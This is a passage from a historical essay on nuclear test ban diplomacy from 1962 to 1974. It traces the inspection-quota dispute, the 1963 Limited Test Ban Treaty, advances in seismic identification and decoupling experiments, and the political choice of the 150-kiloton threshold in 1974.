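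However, seismologists could identify many of those 40 earthquakes without a visit. According to Richards and Zavales, the VELA data indicated that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more would remain unidentified. Inspecting one in five of these would mean two or three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev offered that December. The Americans could reply that they had dropped the threshold by then, so the far more numerous smaller events also counted. The number of inspections the research could justify therefore depended on the smallest test the treaty had to detect.

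Officials on the Soviet side were fairly open that the inspection dispute was political. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, told American negotiators in August 1962 that inspection was an entirely political problem and implied that some events would always remain unidentified, according to the U.S. State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*. The following April, the Romanian delegate in Geneva called the Soviet offer "strictly political" and said that the American figure of seven inspections had no scientific basis either, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Twenty-Third Meeting* (1963).

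Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, made a weaker argument. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, he argued that the American quota had no foundation because the Americans had just cut it in half. But a quota based on the number of earthquakes should fall when the estimate of that number falls. Kennedy's willingness to accept fewer than seven inspections is better evidence against that figure. Burr and Montford found that he would consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work.

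### The two drafts of August 1962

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties. They presented the treaties in Geneva to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which included eight countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

The longer draft would have banned all tests. A commission of four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members would set standards for the seismic stations, most of which the host countries would own and staff. Inspectors could visit any event that seismologists had not positively identified as an earthquake, up to a quota. The draft left the number blank, though the Western delegates said it would be lower than before.

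The shorter draft banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. It set up no commission and included no moratorium on underground tests. It was attractive because it would deal with fallout. Large Soviet and American test series had raised radioactivity around the world by the spring of 1962, and several scientists thought people might soon need protection from radioactive iodine in milk.

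A panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, assessed both drafts. It thought the network in the longer draft could detect underground explosions down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff, the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada Test Site, but only down to 10 to 20 kilotons in loose sediment. Below those yields, the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design. For the shorter draft, the panel considered detection adequate in the atmosphere and oceans. That draft also banned tests in outer space and inland waters, although they would be hard to detect.

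The Soviet government rejected the longer draft because of the inspections and the shorter one because it allowed underground tests. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) reports that the Soviet representative implied his country would keep testing in the atmosphere if the United States kept testing underground. Khrushchev suggested combining the shorter draft with a five-year moratorium on underground tests. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy objected that if the two sides could reach an agreement on underground tests at all, it should not take five years.

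### What Dean told Soviet officials

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both more eager for an agreement. On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year. He thought this would settle the matter because he believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied on 28 December, in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten.

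Dean and Kuznetsov had met twice in New York. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the official account of the meetings in the U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. On 30 October, Dean said that the United States had in mind a "small number" of inspections, without giving a figure. On 7 November, he said eight to ten. Afterwards a Soviet diplomat, Timerbaev, checked the figure with the American who had accompanied Dean, repeating "eight to ten" back to him.

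Dean's letter supports Foster on the main point but differs on what Kuznetsov had said. Dean recalled answering "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked in October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. In November, he wrote, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three. According to Foster's statement, Kuznetsov refused all inspections on both occasions. Both accounts come from American officials who had an interest in denying a mistake.

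Still, a deliberate American offer of three inspections seems unlikely. The United States had never gone below eight, and the conversation with Timerbaev, if Foster described it correctly, shows that the Soviet mission had heard the real figure. An honest misunderstanding seems more likely. The Soviet government had once offered three inspections, so an official who heard an American ask for a "small number" might well have supplied that figure. Dean could also be careless. In July 1962 he reportedly told journalists at Geneva airport that monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary, and Washington corrected him the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

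Soviet officials had other American contacts. Jacobson and Stein list conversations between Fedorov and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who thought five inspections would be a good compromise. Talking to Wiesner could have left a Soviet official expecting fewer than eight.

The misunderstanding probably made it harder for Khrushchev to compromise. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner said Khrushchev later told an American reporter that he had not dared to ask the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, for a higher number because its members would have said Kennedy was playing him for a fool. This account is second-hand and was recorded more than twenty years after the events, but it fits Khrushchev's conduct. The misunderstanding does not explain the whole deadlock, because Kennedy corrected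 the error within ten days and the two governments then had six months to bargain over the remaining gap.

### Black boxes and the conduct of inspections

In September 1962, three American and three Soviet participants in Pugwash, a series of unofficial meetings between Eastern and Western scientists, suggested a possible way round the quota. They proposed a network of sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". Under the plan, as the Federation of American Scientists described it, the host country would deliver the boxes to an international authority for periodic checks, and the authority would analyse the records. Foreign staff would not have to live in the Soviet Union, and the host would find it hard to tamper with the data.

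Khrushchev (1962) welcomed the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 28 September and took the scientists' agreement as a sign that the governments could move quickly. In November the Soviet delegation proposed that black boxes replace both internationally supervised stations and inspections. It later named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help install the equipment.

American officials were less receptive. Kennedy pointed out that none of the American scientists at Pugwash had spoken for the government and that none was a seismologist. His stronger objection was that the proposed sites all lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes. A station in a quiet region helps to detect weak signals, but a station near the earthquakes is more useful for identifying what caused them, and only identification would reduce the need for inspectors. He asked for several stations around Kamchatka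 and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three sites.

In talks in January 1963, the two sides wanted the boxes for different purposes. Tsarapkin said they were there to check the honesty of the Soviet Union's own stations, and that three were enough for this. Foster answered that they could also help locate events, reduce the number of unidentified ones and shrink the area inspectors had to search (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*). Richards and Zavales report that the United States might have settled for seven stations, but the Soviet government would not go above three.

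According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the governments also disagreed about the size of the area to be inspected, the nationality of the inspectors and the criteria for choosing which seismic events to inspect. Khrushchev wanted inspections only in earthquake regions. Kennedy replied that tremors in places that normally had none would be the most suspicious.

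These details affected how useful a quota would be. Seven visits to a small area, on a route chosen by Soviet officials, could be less useful than three with freedom to search. Dean also argued that three inspections a year amounted to one in practice. He reasoned that the United States could never risk using its last inspection, since it would then have none for the rest of the year, and that every earlier request would start a quarrel about using the others. The non-aligned countries proposed a quota covering several years, which would have eased this problem.

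Khrushchev thought the details would be easy to settle once the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections, but Kennedy and Macmillan thought they could not agree on a number until they had settled most of the details. Kennedy and Macmillan admitted that this disagreement had produced an impasse in a joint letter of 15 April 1963, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

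### Why neither side gave way

Khrushchev's stated objection was espionage. On 10 July 1962 he told a congress in Moscow that the American control proposal would create "a legalised system of international espionage" (note to Hillenbrand, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1962). He also had a military reason to worry. In memoirs quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Burr and Montford also found that American officials, including Eisenhower, had valued inspection partly as a way of opening up Soviet society. Kennedy assured Khrushchev that he would not let inspections serve any purpose other than checking for nuclear tests, and offered security measures for the inspectors' journey. But the Soviet government had reason to doubt this promise because the United States had flown U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory.

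American officials feared secret tests. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the proposed system could detect most explosions down to 1 kiloton in granite, but only down to 20 kilotons in loose sediment. He added that a large cavity could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Kennedy said that month that a treaty had to give assurance of detecting a *series* of secret tests. Foster had already told a Senate committee that no single test was likely to change the strategic balance.

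Inspections would probably not have added much to that assurance. In 1960, several members of a congressional committee concluded that an inspection had almost no chance of finding evidence of a violation. Wiesner recalled that most of Kennedy's advisers never expected to carry one out. Inspections mattered because opponents could otherwise claim that the Soviet Union was testing in secret and that nobody could prove it was not. "So the exact number really didn't matter," Wiesner said. By his account, Kennedy refused to go down to five inspections because senators had threatened to vote against the treaty.

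### Khrushchev accepts a partial ban

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow. Khrushchev praised the speech but repeated that he would not allow inspections. On 2 July he said that Western insistence on inspections had made an underground ban impossible, and offered to ban tests everywhere else. He had rejected nearly the same treaty the year before. This time he did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests.

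No change in seismology explained this. The missile crisis and the better mood between the two leaders probably helped, as did the Soviet Union's worsening quarrel with China, which was developing its own bomb. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use a test ban to isolate the Chinese.

Kennedy had instructed Harriman to seek a comprehensive treaty and settle for a partial one if necessary. The talks began on 15 July. Harriman had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, and the Americans tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet colleagues. Soviet officials replied that all of them were away from Moscow or unavailable. The Americans gave up after a few days, and the negotiators turned to the short Western draft of 1962. They initialled the finished text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

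### What the treaty prohibits

Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The words "any other" cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, which the 1962 draft had permitted. The final treaty bans these too because, as acting secretary of state George Ball explained to Kennedy, it would be difficult to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test without additional controls.

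The treaty does not expressly permit underground tests. It forbids explosions "in any other environment" if they cause radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that conducts them. According to Bechhoefer, the drafters chose this wording because a simple exemption for underground tests would have let a government bury a bomb three feet deep under loose soil and spread almost as much fallout as an open-air test. Under the debris clause, an underground explosion that leaks is legal as long as the debris stays inside the country. This favours large states, since debris from the middle of Siberia has much further to travel to a border than debris from Panama.

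The treaty provides no inspectors, monitoring network or organisation for verification, so each party relies on what its own instruments can detect from outside. The treaty has no end date, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all test explosions, and Article I states that the debris clause's implied permission for underground tests does not prejudice a later ban on them.

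### The Senate and the four safeguards

Ratification needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Kennedy wanted a larger majority. He believed he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons only by testing energetically "in all environments".

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Maxwell Taylor, told the Senate that the military would support the treaty only with four safeguards:

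- The United States would continue an extensive programme of underground tests.
- It would maintain modern weapons laboratories and research programmes.
- It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
- It would improve its ability to detect violations.

Kennedy accepted all four. Glenn Seaborg, who then ran the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the Chiefs' support had come at "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, likewise supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. Teller urged the Senate to reject it. Bethe regretted the lack of a comprehensive ban but called the treaty a useful first step.

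The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy ratified it on 7 October, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### Did detection limits keep underground tests out?

According to the State Department's history, the three environments were those in which both sides agreed that their existing systems could police a ban. There is much truth in this, since seismologists in 1963 could not identify every underground event from a distance. If they could have, the inspections at the center of the dispute that blocked a comprehensive treaty would have been unnecessary. Identifying events was a bigger problem than detecting them. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told senators in March 1963 that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions inside it.

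Governments had to judge how much doubt to accept, because the same instruments and earthquakes were compatible with three, five or seven inspections. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, accepted that a comprehensive ban carried some risk of cheating but thought that having no treaty was riskier. The 1963 treaty also banned tests in outer space, although Nitze's panel had warned that they would be hard to detect. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that the treaty covered only what governments could detect.

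Concern about fallout could also explain why the treaty excluded underground tests. Rock contains the debris of a deep explosion, so a treaty written only to protect public health would have had much the same scope as one based on detection limits. The clause on debris that crosses borders fits both purposes, because such debris pollutes the neighbouring country and also gives its scientists samples to collect.

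Even an agreed inspection quota might not have saved the comprehensive treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that Congress probably lacked the votes for one, whatever number the Soviet government accepted. The Senate's later vote on the limited treaty makes this plausible. That treaty received 80 votes from the 99 senators voting, 14 more than it needed, but it had the support of the Joint Chiefs. A comprehensive treaty would have prohibited the first safeguard they wanted, which was continued underground testing.

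Wiesner, however, recalled that Kennedy toured the country after the limited treaty and met so much enthusiasm for a test ban that he felt he should have fought harder for a comprehensive one. Public enthusiasm might have moved some senators, though it would not have given the Joint Chiefs a reason to stop testing. Doubts about verification were also part of the congressional opposition, so it is hard to separate the verification problem from the political one. Perfect seismic detection would have removed the opponents' most respectable argument and made a comprehensive ban considerably more likely, but the laboratories and the Chiefs would still have opposed it because they wanted to go on testing.

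## 1963 to 1973: underground testing goes on and seismology catches up

The Limited Test Ban Treaty moved most nuclear testing underground but did not end it. According to Richards and Zavales, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after negotiations for a full ban failed, or about one a week. The tests gave seismologists many explosions to study. Within about ten years, seismologists could distinguish most explosions from earthquakes at distances of thousands of kilometres, but governments did not extend the ban.

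### What the treaty changed

The treaty greatly reduced fallout. By the end of 1963, 113 countries had joined the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in signing it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, but both eventually stopped. China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

The treaty did much less to restrain weapons development, because laboratories could test new designs underground. The United States also had less use for atmospheric tests because its official strategy had begun to shift in 1962 towards attacking Soviet weapons, which made very large warheads less desirable. Teller complained that the country still needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of nuclear explosions, but the treaty's supporters accepted that loss.

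In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), the historian Richard Rhodes argues that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. To test underground, a country has to drill a deep hole and seal it. The argument is plausible, but the cost did not stop every newcomer. China, which stayed outside the treaty, tested its first bomb in 1964, and India, which joined it, carried out its first test underground in 1974.

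Critics of the treaty have often argued instead that it removed the public pressure for a full ban by ending most fallout. This probably explains part of what followed, though some pressure remained. In the early 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff still worried about "continued international and domestic demands" for a comprehensive treaty.

### VELA and the standardized network

The Defense Department had begun the VELA research programme in September 1959 to detect smaller explosions, find reliable ways of identifying them, and develop techniques for on-site inspection.

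VELA transformed seismology, which had been a small and poorly funded science. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel proposed about $18 million a year for instruments and research, and the government spent that much. The National Research Council puts total spending on seismology under the programme at $202 million before 1970, much of it for building and running arrays. The annual budget for research and array development fell from $31 million in 1970 to $12 million by 1973.

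In the 1950s, seismologists worked mostly from paper records that rarely left the institution that made them, and no single instrument could record both strong and weak signals. The Berkner panel recommended fitting 100 to 200 existing stations with modern instruments, and the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) in response. *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (Whitcomb, 1971) reports 115 stations in 61 countries and territories. Because the instruments were identical, seismologists could compare the size of a wave at different stations without first adjusting for differences in equipment.

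The network served earthquake research as well as test monitoring, and its records helped to establish the modern theory of how the Earth's plates move. To help detect bomb tests, its designers adjusted the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events, according to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*. However, the stations were spread over the non-communist world, so coverage was thinnest where American officials most wanted data.

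The United States also decided to build seven small arrays on its own territory, following the design the Conference of Experts had recommended in 1958. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,200 kilometres away. American seismologists then thought that this magnitude corresponded to 1 kiloton, but they did not expect to reliably identify events smaller than the equivalent of about 5 kilotons. New instruments had improved detection faster than identification, which still needed a better method.

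### Comparing two magnitudes

The method that succeeded compares the sizes of two kinds of wave from the same event. Seismologists calculate a body-wave magnitude (mb) from P-waves at about one cycle per second, and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from surface waves at about one cycle every 20 seconds.

An earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb. The fault that slips in an earthquake involves a much larger volume of rock than the small region around a bomb, and a large source produces long waves more efficiently. The sideways movement of the fault also puts more of the energy into S-waves and surface waves. To classify an event, an analyst goes through four steps:

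1. Measure the P-waves at several stations, correct for distance, and average the results to get mb.
2. Do the same with the surface waves, which arrive minutes later, to get Ms.
3. Plot the event on a chart of Ms against mb that already shows known earthquakes and explosions, preferably from the same region.
4. See which group the event falls into. If it falls between the two, the method does not identify it.

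It took researchers several attempts to find that they could tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the size of the surface waves with that of the other waves. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialised in quarry blasts, noticed that records of nuclear explosions often showed a strong P-wave and no S-wave. He called this the "lonesome P", but many explosions did produce S-waves, so it was not a reliable way to identify them. In June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks, James Brune and colleagues published a comparison of 35 explosions with more than 100 earthquakes. When the other waves were of similar size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from explosions.

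Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then compared the two standard magnitudes, body-wave magnitude (mb) and surface-wave magnitude (Ms), using distant recordings. An American underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would be expected to have an Ms of about 6.1. In 1967 they used this comparison to identify two events in southern Algeria as underground nuclear explosions.

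In 1971 Lambert and Alexander compared explosions at the Nevada Test Site with earthquakes in Nevada. On their chart the two groups fell along separate lines 0.8 magnitude units apart, so an earthquake's surface waves were on average about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as large as those of an explosion with the same mb. The method appeared reliable to below mb 4, and the groups did not seem to merge at small magnitudes. The results became public several years later.

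Nevada was a good place to try the method because the earthquakes and explosions occurred in the same region. But because the data came from only that region, the chart could not simply be applied to Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the positions of the earthquake and explosion groups vary somewhat by region, and that an occasional Nevada explosion falls between the two groups.

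Signal strength was a bigger limitation. Below about mb 4.5, surface waves are often too weak to measure from outside a country as large as the Soviet Union. This affects explosions most, because weak surface waves are what distinguish them from earthquakes. An analyst who finds no surface waves may suspect an explosion but cannot calculate its Ms. Waves from other events also hide the surface waves of 10 to 20 percent of small events, though recordings from more than one nearby station largely solve that problem.

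In 1983 Lynn Sykes, Jack Evernden and Inés Cifuentes studied larger events, those of mb 4.5 or more. Depth and location resolved 90 percent of them, and comparing Ms with mb identified the rest. By the formulas Richards and Zavales quote, an explosion of magnitude 4.5 would have a yield of about 5 kilotons in Nevada but only a little over 1 kiloton at the main Soviet test site.

### Salmon and Sterling

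None of this settled whether a country could hide a test by decoupling it in a large cavity, which nobody had yet tried with a nuclear explosion.

VELA's decoupling project, DRIBBLE, was to include six explosions, some in cavities. Its planners expected to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard a decoupled test would be, even without the need for secrecy. This is only one project, but it is better evidence about construction than calculations are.

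According to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*, the experimenters made their cavity with SALMON, a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion set off about 830 metres underground in the Tatum Salt Dome on 22 October 1964. The device was packed tightly into the salt, and the explosion left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. On 3 December 1966 they hung a 0.38-kiloton device in the cavity and detonated it in a test called STERLING. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes a chemical explosion of about 2 tons, which they set off in a nearby hole for further comparison.

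SALMON had about 14 times the yield of STERLING, so its signal would have been larger even without the cavity. After allowing for this, analysts concluded that the cavity had weakened low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70, which lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units. Latter had calculated a factor of 300 in 1959, equivalent to 2.5 units. Decoupling therefore worked, but less well than the American delegation had warned in Geneva. It would still reduce the magnitude of a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada to about 2.6, far too small for the WWSSN to identify.

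The muffling was much weaker at high frequencies. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a factor of about 7 at 20 cycles per second, for explosions scaled to 1 kiloton. Stations close enough to record these frequencies would therefore have a better chance of detecting a decoupled test. But the high-frequency evidence is less certain, partly because the instruments that recorded SALMON were unreliable above 20 cycles per second. A later analysis, *Experimental spectral analysis of SALMON/STERLING decoupling*, used recordings from 27 kilometres away. At 25 cycles per second, SALMON's P-waves were about 17 times as strong as STERLING's, and its surface waves about 100 times as strong. *Sterling revisited* found that the original seismic analysis had not properly accounted for noise.

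The experiment also left open whether a country could make a suitable cavity in secret. At SALMON's ratio, decoupling a 10-kiloton test would first require an explosion of more than 140 kilotons to create the cavity, which seismologists would detect. A country could instead dissolve the salt with water, but a cavity for a 5-kiloton test would be about 86 metres across, and making it could take up to a year of continuous pumping and leave enormous amounts of brine to dispose of. On the other hand, the salt dome contained all the radioactive products of both explosions, so leaking gas would not necessarily reveal a test.

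A larger Soviet test in 1976 was less well hidden. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity big enough to fully decouple only about 3. The signal fell by a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded an event of magnitude 4.1. Nobody had tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is much more common than thick salt but contains cracks through which gas could escape. So although STERLING showed that a small test in salt could be muffled, it gave much less reason to think that a government could hide a whole test programme this way.

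### Why better monitoring did not bring a wider ban

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the monitoring capability that the United States had wanted in 1963. They did so without the 170 posts that the Conference of Experts had recommended, which nobody built. Richards and Zavales estimate that with those posts, monitoring could have extended down to magnitude 3.

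The claim is strongest for a ban on tests of magnitude 4.75 and above, the limit Eisenhower proposed in 1960, though the WWSSN would still have needed more stations in and around the Soviet Union. It is weaker for the treaty Kennedy sought, which had no lower limit, because distant stations missed small tests. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists searched archives of recordings made in Central Asia and found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site that they had not recognised from distant signals. Most were below 1 kiloton.

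Governments could have responded to this by banning only the larger tests. In 1964, all the non-aligned countries in the Geneva disarmament talks except Sweden and Ethiopia supported a proposal to ban tests above about magnitude 4.75, according to the official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025). They chose this level because they thought seismologists could identify such tests without on-site inspections. The United States did not comment on the proposal, though it should have been attractive if the detection limit alone had determined what Washington was willing to ban.

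In *NSSM 128* (1971), Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret review of test ban policy and gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, a representative on the panel. The following June, Odeen (1972), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Program Analysis Staff, National Security Council*, told Kissinger that the American insistence on inspections was losing credibility because seismic detection had improved. He described the reasons for holding a meeting on the subject as "essentially political and bureaucratic".

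Nixon's advisers were not convinced that a treaty had become possible. In *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, David recommended no further moves towards a comprehensive ban, drawing largely on an expert panel's technical study. The Joint Chiefs complained that "misleading information" about the detection of small tests might push the United States into a treaty without adequate verification. They had some basis for this, because identification from a distance was still poor below magnitude 4.5 and STERLING had shown that decoupling worked.

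But the armed forces and the laboratories wanted to keep testing, as they had in 1963, however good the monitoring became. Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos, later described testing as "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". Their wish to keep testing explains the American silence in 1964 better than the limits of seismology do, although fear of decoupled tests may have contributed.

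The Soviet government still said that inspections were unnecessary, so neither side had moved far on the issue that had blocked a full ban in 1963. The chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee noted in the Congressional Record for 1973 that experts had described the progress in seismic identification at hearings in 1971 and 1972, while underground testing continued "unimpeded". A resolution before the U.S. Senate that year called on Nixon to promote negotiations for a comprehensive treaty.

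## 1974: how the 150-kiloton limit was chosen

In early 1974 Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, that his government would like to do something about nuclear testing at the next summit. Jan Lodal, a member of Kissinger's White House staff, set out the options for him in *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. Lodal wrote that distant seismometers could detect and identify all but about 2 percent of events as large as an ordinary 5-kiloton explosion, leaving about four doubtful events a year. He concluded that the United States could verify with high confidence a ban on tests above magnitude 4.5, which he equated with 5 kilotons in hard rock and up to 50 in soft rock.

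In July the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, which is 30 times Lodal's lower figure and three times his higher one. When American officials proposed 150, they already thought they could verify compliance with a much lower limit. The common account, that detection limits set the scope of the test ban treaties, therefore does not explain this number.

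Lodal thought that secret tests below magnitude 4.5 would have little strategic effect, so even a total ban carried only a modest risk of harmful cheating. But he saw little to gain from any new restriction and advised Kissinger to take no initiative. If Kissinger needed an initiative for political reasons, Lodal recommended a threshold ban, which he called "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". It was easier to verify than the alternatives and would meet less opposition at home.

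Both governments had political reasons. Their talks on limiting long-range missiles were stuck, and they wanted to show that détente, the relaxation of tension between them, was still producing results. Lodal suspected that the Soviet leaders also wanted to embarrass China, which was still testing and could not join. A secret history by State Department historians, *Historical Research Project No. 1454 United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), put the discussions at the 1974 summit under the heading "Harmony for Its Own Sake".

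### From magnitude 4.5 to magnitude 5.75

Kissinger agreed that a threshold ban made the most sense but asked how it would affect the warhead for Trident, a new submarine-launched missile. Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior State Department adviser, replied in a March memorandum, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. They wrote that a limit would hinder but not prevent improvements to weapons with yields above the threshold, because designers could test some changes at reduced yield. The government withheld six lines of this passage when it released the memorandum, and those lines probably contained the answer about Trident.

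They compared three possible thresholds. A magnitude of 4.0 would allow tests of 2 to 20 kilotons, depending on the rock, and would tempt the two sides to muffle larger ones in cavities. A magnitude of 4.5 would allow 5 to 50 kilotons. A magnitude of 5.75 would allow about 140 kilotons in hard rock, and they warned that this would be "an international laughing matter" unless the two sides firmly committed to lowering the threshold later.

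Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger either to name no figure in Moscow or to name a very high one, such as magnitude 5.75, which means a seismic signal about 18 times as strong as magnitude 4.5. They gave this advice because a study of test ban policy was unfinished and government agencies had not agreed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any threshold because they feared it would lead to a total ban, though they would object much less to a high one.

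The same memorandum says the threshold should match both what the United States could verify from outside and "the level of testing we wish to continue". The first standard implied a threshold of 4.5, but the agencies wanted one well above that, which makes it possible to tell which standard mattered more.

### The June decision

Kissinger went to Moscow at the end of March. The American side again objected to a comprehensive ban, citing verification problems, according to the U.S. State Department. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, still publicly called for such a ban. In a televised speech on 14 June, he offered to limit underground tests at once and end them on an agreed timetable, according to the American embassy's report in the State Department's *Brezhnev Urges Underground Test Ban*.

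Nixon had ordered the study that Lodal and Sonnenfeldt were waiting for. The State Department's *National Security Study Memorandum 195* shows that he asked for an assessment of thresholds "at various yield/magnitude levels", so the agencies had lower limits to consider. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission set out their terms in June, in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974). They wanted a threshold of magnitude 5.8, with five tests a year allowed above it for a limited period. They asked for unambiguous means of monitoring Soviet tests, but they also said that a treaty must let the United States modernise its nuclear forces, certify its deployed weapons, and keep its laboratories capable.

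The magnitude threshold requested by the agencies responsible for testing can be converted roughly into a yield. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt equated magnitude 5.75 with 140 kilotons in hard rock. If magnitude rises with yield from that point at the rate in Murphy's formula for Nevada, magnitude 5.8 corresponds to about 160 kilotons, and the eventual 150-kiloton limit to about magnitude 5.77. The treaty's limit was thus very close to what the agencies had requested, although they did not get their five larger tests.

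Nixon's decision that month left the exact number open. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told the agencies that the limit "must be at least 100 KT". Lodal's figures rule out an inability to verify smaller tests as the reason for this minimum. Kissinger also ordered the agencies to plan how to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons before the treaty took effect.

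### The exchange in Moscow

Nixon met Brezhnev in Moscow between 27 June and 3 July. According to the American memorandum, Kissinger reported that the United States had proposed 150 kilotons and a single threshold. Brezhnev complained that the Americans would not accept a complete ban, and said that to the public this would look like continuing the arms race. He then said he would accept 150 kilotons, "a big concession on our part", for the sake of friendly relations and progress on strategic arms. Nobody in the recorded exchange connected the figure with what seismometers could detect.

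Roland Timerbaev, the Soviet diplomat who had checked Dean's inspection figure in 1962, helped negotiate the treaty's text but was not present when the leaders settled the number. He later published an account, based on his March 1984 diary, of what William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, had told him at an embassy reception that month. In this second-hand version, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger thought that too high, and he and Gromyko agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was also slightly too high, and Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev left the room to confer with two colleagues and came back to accept. When Gromyko kept arguing for 200, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen, a detail Timerbaev got from the Soviet interpreter.

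The American memorandum confirms that the United States proposed 150 kilotons and that Brezhnev accepted. It mentions neither the private conference nor any objection from Gromyko, who supplies the word "kilotons" when Brezhnev pauses after "150". The bargaining over 200 could have happened earlier. The figure of 600 is harder to reconcile with the June paper from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, unless it was an earlier demand or referred to the five larger tests a year.

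The Soviet testing agencies were not eager for a low limit either. Timerbaev recalled that they wanted a descending scale that would allow one or two explosions of more than a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. He had expected the leaders to settle on a single limit between 100 and 300 kilotons.

| Date in 1974 | Proposed or discussed by | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Lodal | magnitude 4.5 (5 to 50 kilotons), as a verifiable limit |
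| March | Lodal and Sonnenfeldt | no figure, or magnitude 5.75 (about 140 kilotons in hard rock) |
| June | Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission | magnitude 5.8, with five larger tests a year for a time |
| June | Nixon | at least 100 kilotons |
| Summit | United States, accepted by Brezhnev | 150 kilotons |

### No seismological reason for the number

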